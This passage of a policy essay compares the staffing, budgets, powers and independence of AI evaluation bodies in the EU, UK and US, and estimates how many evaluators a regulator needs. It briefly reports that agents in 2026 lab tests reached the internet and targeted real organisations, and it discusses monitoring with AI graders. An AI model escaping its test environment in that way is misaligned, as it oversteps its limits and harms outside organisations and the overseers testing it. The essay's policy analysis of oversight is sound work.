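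Scherer wanted each body to do what it does best. The legislature would set the goals and create an agency of specialists to certify AI systems as safe. Certification would be voluntary. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence in court. If the system was uncertified, they could claim the full amount from any company that had developed, sold or operated it, without proving negligence. To get a certificate, a developer would give the agency its source code and test results, and the agency's staff would then run their own tests. Scherer didn't want to give the agency power to ban products, but acknowledged that an approval process like the one for medicines might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

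John Danaher, who summarised the proposal for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, questioned whether an agency's staff could certify AI systems as safe. If the systems can act in ways their designers didn't foresee, the staff may be no better than the designers at predicting what they will do.

Some of Scherer's proposal has held up. He suggested that the agency might forbid tests on networked computers, and in 2026 agents in tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reached the internet and targeted real organisations. He also expected large, visible companies to lead the field. That is true of frontier models, but not of what people do with open-weight models after downloading them. But regulators can now learn much less from source code than he assumed, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights. The EU has also gone further than he wanted by giving its AI Office the power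 to order a model off the market.

Scherer's most accurate prediction was that agencies would struggle to hire experts when they need them most. When a technology is new, he argued, the few people who understand it can earn so much in industry that they are unlikely to join an agency.

### The AI Office, AISI and CAISSI

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. These figures come from a reply to the European Parliament described in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in July 2026, days before the Office gained its enforcement powers. The two counts may use different dates or definitions. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a total of 71 for the safety unit and the unit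 that handles regulation and compliance. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises them.

AISI is larger. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The technical staff have since grown to more than 100, according to the annual report of the UK's science and technology department, DSIT.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's annual budget. That figure comes from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, which calls CAISSI "tiny".

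| | AI Office (EU) | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140, with 71 in the compliance and safety units | About 250 in August 2025; now more than 100 technical staff | A small division of the Commerce Department |
| Money | €46.5 million (2025 figure) | £100 million at its start; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year |
| Pay | $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 advertisements, with low taxes | Above usual civil service rates, below industry | Most federal pay scales stop just below $200,000 |
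| Power over developers | Can demand information and access, impose fines and order withdrawal | None | None of its own |

AISI has the most technical staff of the three bodies but no legal power over developers. The AI Office has considerable power but far fewer people to evaluate models. The American body has the smallest budget, even though most of the leading developers are American.

### Technical staff, pay and hiring rules

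A regulator without technical staff can receive a developer's safety case, but it can't tell whether the tests behind it were any good. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed policy documents from the EU, the US and China and found that many assumed technical tools that didn't exist. For example, EU and US rules required developers to report large training runs, but nobody had a method for checking whether a large model was being trained. A regulator therefore needs staff who can run existing tests and also some who can invent new ones, who are harder to hire.

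The AI Office's advertised salaries are good by European university standards, but technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, according to Transformer. That would pay for 8 to 18 of the advertised posts. Public bodies don't have to match industry pay, because some people will accept less money for work they think matters. The AI Office has recruited from Google and Oxford, but it has also lost at least two people to AISI. AISI can pay more than usual civil service rates, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it still pays less than the private sector. The shortage of technical staff is one reason why Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to do much of the regulatory work.

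Changing hiring rules may cost less than raising pay. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 posts in 2027. Applicants must be EU citizens, know a second EU language and pass the EU's staff selection tests. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. Some of the posts are for lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals, so fewer than 40 will go to evaluators.

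Transformer found that some candidates took other jobs while their applications took months to process, and that pressure to balance nationalities shrank the pool further. AISI can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many of its technical roles. Citizenship rules are meant to protect the trade secrets these officials will see, which foreign governments want. Vetting each applicant would do this better than a language requirement, which may exclude an excellent red-teamer for a reason largely unrelated to the job.

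### How many evaluators would it take?

Suppose a regulator covers 8 developers, each of which makes 5 major releases a year. Suppose also that each evaluation takes 30 person-weeks and that an evaluator works 40 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training.

- 8 × 5 = 40 evaluations a year
- 40 × 30 = 1,200 person-weeks
- 1,200 ÷ 40 = 30 full-time evaluators

Thirty person-weeks is a modest allowance for an evaluation. METR spent about 28 person-weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026, mostly on a single question about the pace of research. If each evaluation took 60 person-weeks and nothing else changed, the regulator would need 60 evaluators, far more than the 36 people in the AI Office's whole evaluation unit.

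Neither figure includes staff to investigate incidents, try to break safeguards or take a developer to court. A regulator staffed for the average workload would also have queues when several models came out at once. Thirty evaluators could form six teams of five, and each team would take six weeks to evaluate a model. If all eight developers released a model in the same week, two of the models would wait six weeks for their evaluation to start.

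If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year with overheads, 30 would use $7.5 million of CAISSI's $10 million, and 60 would cost $15 million. In Europe, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the compliance and safety units need at least 200 staff. They would have 111 with all 40 new posts filled. Voss's figure looks reasonable once the work beyond evaluation is included.

### Computing power and secure facilities

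Without enough computing power, a regulator will underestimate what a model can do. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". One attempt at AISI's simulated company networks cost about $85 with the closed models it tested. At that price, 3,000 attempts would cost $255,000, and running that many for each of 40 releases would cost $10.2 million, slightly more than CAISSI's budget.

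Few evaluators would run such a long test 3,000 times, and developers often let them use their models for free. But a developer that pays for the computing can also limit it. A regulator should have enough money of its own to continue a test when the free allowance runs out, particularly if the early results look bad.

A regulator most needs secure facilities when it tests a model without its safeguards or reads evidence that a developer has removed from its public reports. Developers would have good reason to refuse both if attackers could easily break into the regulator's network. The regulator needs isolated computers, vetted staff and a room for documents that mustn't leave the building. It also needs to contain the agents it tests, as AISI learned in July. The AI Office has advertised for specialists in protecting model weights and in confidential computing, which keeps data secure even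 while a computer is processing it.

Some of this capacity can come from other parts of government. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, already supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos. Borrowing a secure facility makes sense for occasional work, but a regulator running 40 evaluations a year would repeatedly have to wait its turn.

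### Legal powers, lasting money and quick revisions

A regulator without legal authority can't make a developer hand over evidence or repair a fault. AISI, for example, has to depend on goodwill. But each new power also brings more work. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, as summarised by the European Parliament, the AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of many AI systems developed by the same company, or corporate group, as their underlying model. The amendments provide for adequate staff, money and technical resources for the Office, but what counts as adequate will depend on each year's budget.

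The regulator also needs lasting funding. Without it, the regulator will struggle to follow a system over several years and keep the staff who know the system's history. In its advertisement, the Commission makes the 2027 posts subject to that year's budget and reserves the right to stop recruiting. In Britain, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports an additional £120 million for AISI, but no statute stops a later government from spending the money on something else.

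CAISSI has the same weakness. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. A House committee advanced the bill in June. Even if it passes, it would only permit Congress to fund the centre, and Congress would still decide the amount in a separate vote each year.

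Revising rules quickly matters most after an incident reveals that a test or safeguard doesn't work. Scherer describes the usual American procedure, in which an agency prepares an analysis, gets approval from a White House office and invites public comments. By the time the rule takes effect, the product may have done its damage or become obsolete. He proposed a fast track for rules about testing, in which an amendment would apply immediately, with public comments and a confirming vote to follow.

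AISI tightened its own test environments within about two months of the July incident. A regulator that wanted every developer to do the same would need something like Scherer's fast track. That fast track shouldn't cover everything, though. Scherer would have required the legislature to approve any change to the definition of AI, because that definition determines whom the agency can regulate.

Speed may also get too much attention. In The Regulatory Review's *Why Is Tech Regulation so Hard?*, the political scientist Ido Sivan-Sevilla argues that technology regulation fails mainly because companies have conflicting interests and far greater capacity than regulators. He has a point, because even a quickly adopted rule doesn't help until someone can check compliance with it.

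### Independence from companies

A regulator that depends on companies, whether for fees or gifts, will find it hard to publish findings they dislike. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200 million of model credits to a new UK biosecurity programme, which includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.

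The credits don't pay AISI's evaluators, and they may well help protect people from disease. But they could be worth more than the £120 million of new money for AISI, and ministers who have planned a research programme around them would risk losing them if AISI criticised the donors. The government could reduce this risk by getting a contract the companies can't cancel, and by keeping the officials who manage the credits away from decisions about testing.

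### Independence from politicians

Political pressure can make a regulator pass a dangerous model that the government wants on the market, or fail a safe one whose developer has angered the president. CAISI is the current test case for how well an evaluator can resist such pressure.

CAISI has had little stable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since then.

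In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier.

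On November 8 the Associated Press added, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that President Trump had formally set up his Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. The White House also promised continued American leadership in AI.

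These reports contain no evidence that anyone changed a test result. But CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Publication would be the easiest way for outsiders to notice interference. ABC News contrasts this with US car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results.

Being close to the head of government isn't necessarily a problem, since an evaluator whom ministers ignore can't protect anybody. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, offers applicants "direct lines to No. 10", and the institute lists the Prime Minister's AI adviser as its chief technology officer. It matters more whether politicians can change a result, delay its publication or dismiss the person who signed it. Informal reporting is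 particularly worrying because it leaves no record of what politicians asked for.

Complete independence would make a regulator less accountable to voters. Scherer recalls that critics of America's independent agencies in the 1930s called them a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government, because voters couldn't remove the people who ran them. A sensible division of responsibility would let elected politicians set the tolerable failure rate, say 1 in 1,000 for a refund agent, and let evaluators decide whether a particular agent meets it.

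### A comparison with nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has most of what an AI regulator lacks. In 2024 it had nearly 3,000 staff and a budget of more than $900 million, and the US had 94 working power reactors. That is about 30 staff per reactor, though some staff regulate other uses of nuclear material. Fees from the companies it regulates cover most of the budget.

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it because critics thought the two jobs conflicted. CAISSI has "Advancing Innovation" in its name and belongs to a department that promotes American business, so it is closer to that older arrangement.

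But an AI regulator would have more trouble finding experts than a nuclear regulator does. The US government built reactors before private companies did, and its navy still trains people to run them, so the nuclear regulator can recruit from many experts trained at public expense. Governments didn't build the frontier AI models, and the people who did mostly work for the companies. A nuclear regulator also has more time. A reactor's first licence lasts 40 years and its design changes slowly, whereas the AI regulator in the staffing estimate would see 40 new models every year. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission complain that its reviews are so slow and costly that they discourage new reactors, and a similar pace would be unworkable for AI.

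Even the legal independence of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission is less secure than it looks. The law gives its five commissioners fixed terms and lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without citing any of these grounds. A statute can make interference harder and more visible, but probably can't prevent it.

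### Fees, secondments and pooled testing

Industry fees would be the most direct way to get lasting funding. If the regulator cost $60 million a year and eight developers split that equally, each would pay $7.5 million. That would hurt a small company far more than a large one, so fees should rise with revenue.

Fees can also influence the regulator's decisions. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration began charging companies for reviewing medicines, and in return it accepted deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that medicines the agency approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other medicines, though the agency disputed their data. An AI regulator should collect the same fee whether a model passes, fails or is delayed, and the legislature should set the amount without seeking developers' agreement.

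Secondments bring in experts for a year or two without changing the permanent pay scales. Someone who recently trained models at a developer knows things that aren't in any manual, but may want to return to that company and may still own shares in it. If a secondee has $2 million of shares in a developer and an adverse finding would cut their value by 10%, the finding would cost that person $200,000, more than the AI Office's highest advertised salary. Keeping secondees away from their own employer's models doesn't fully solve the problem, because they would still learn its competitors' secrets. Universities and non-profit evaluators are therefore safer sources of secondees, though their staff will know less about the newest models. Secondees from developers could still write test software or train permanent staff.

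Pooled testing would save the most work. If three regulators each did the 40 evaluations alone, they would need 90 evaluators in total. If two thirds of each evaluation were the same for all three, 20 people could do the shared part and each regulator would need only 10 more, or 50 in total. Some of the groundwork exists already. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

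A fault in shared testing software could make a dangerous model look safe in three countries at once, so each regulator should repeat a few of the others' tests with different tools. Politics can also interrupt the sharing, as it did when AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days. A regulator that wants to fine a developer will have to show a court its evidence, which it may not be able to do if a foreign agency ran the test and treats the logs as secret. Pooling therefore works best for the standard tests, with each country keeping enough staff to investigate a serious case alone.

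### AI tools that judge other AI

AI tools can already write test cases, search millions of transcripts and grade answers. If they halved the work in each evaluation to 15 person-weeks, the regulator would need 15 evaluators instead of 30.

Some of the work doesn't need AI. Sivan-Sevilla proposes that the law define compliance in a form that computers can check automatically. If retailers had to supply payment records in a fixed format, an ordinary program could check them for refunds above the limit. Regulators could then reserve AI for questions that require judgement, such as whether an agent misled a customer.

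The best model for grading an AI system's answers may come from a company that the regulator supervises. A model may miss the same problems as the system it grades, particularly if the same developer trained both, and may pass a harmful answer because it would have given the same one. The developer can also update the model in ways that make its new grades impossible to compare with earlier ones.

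A regulator can limit these risks by using models from at least two developers and never relying on a developer's model for the final judgment on that developer's products. It can also test the tool by planting known breaches. Suppose staff hide 50 among 10,000 transcripts and the tool finds 45. It missed 10%, but with only 50 examples, the true miss rate for breaches of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The test doesn't measure how well the tool finds kinds of breaches that nobody thought to plant, so people would still have to read some of the transcripts it marked as harmless.

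The regulator should also keep a second tool on its own computers, such as an open-weight model, even if it is less capable. A government evaluator who relied on Fable 5 to grade tests would have lost access to it under the June 2026 order, just when the government needed someone to test Fable's new safeguards.
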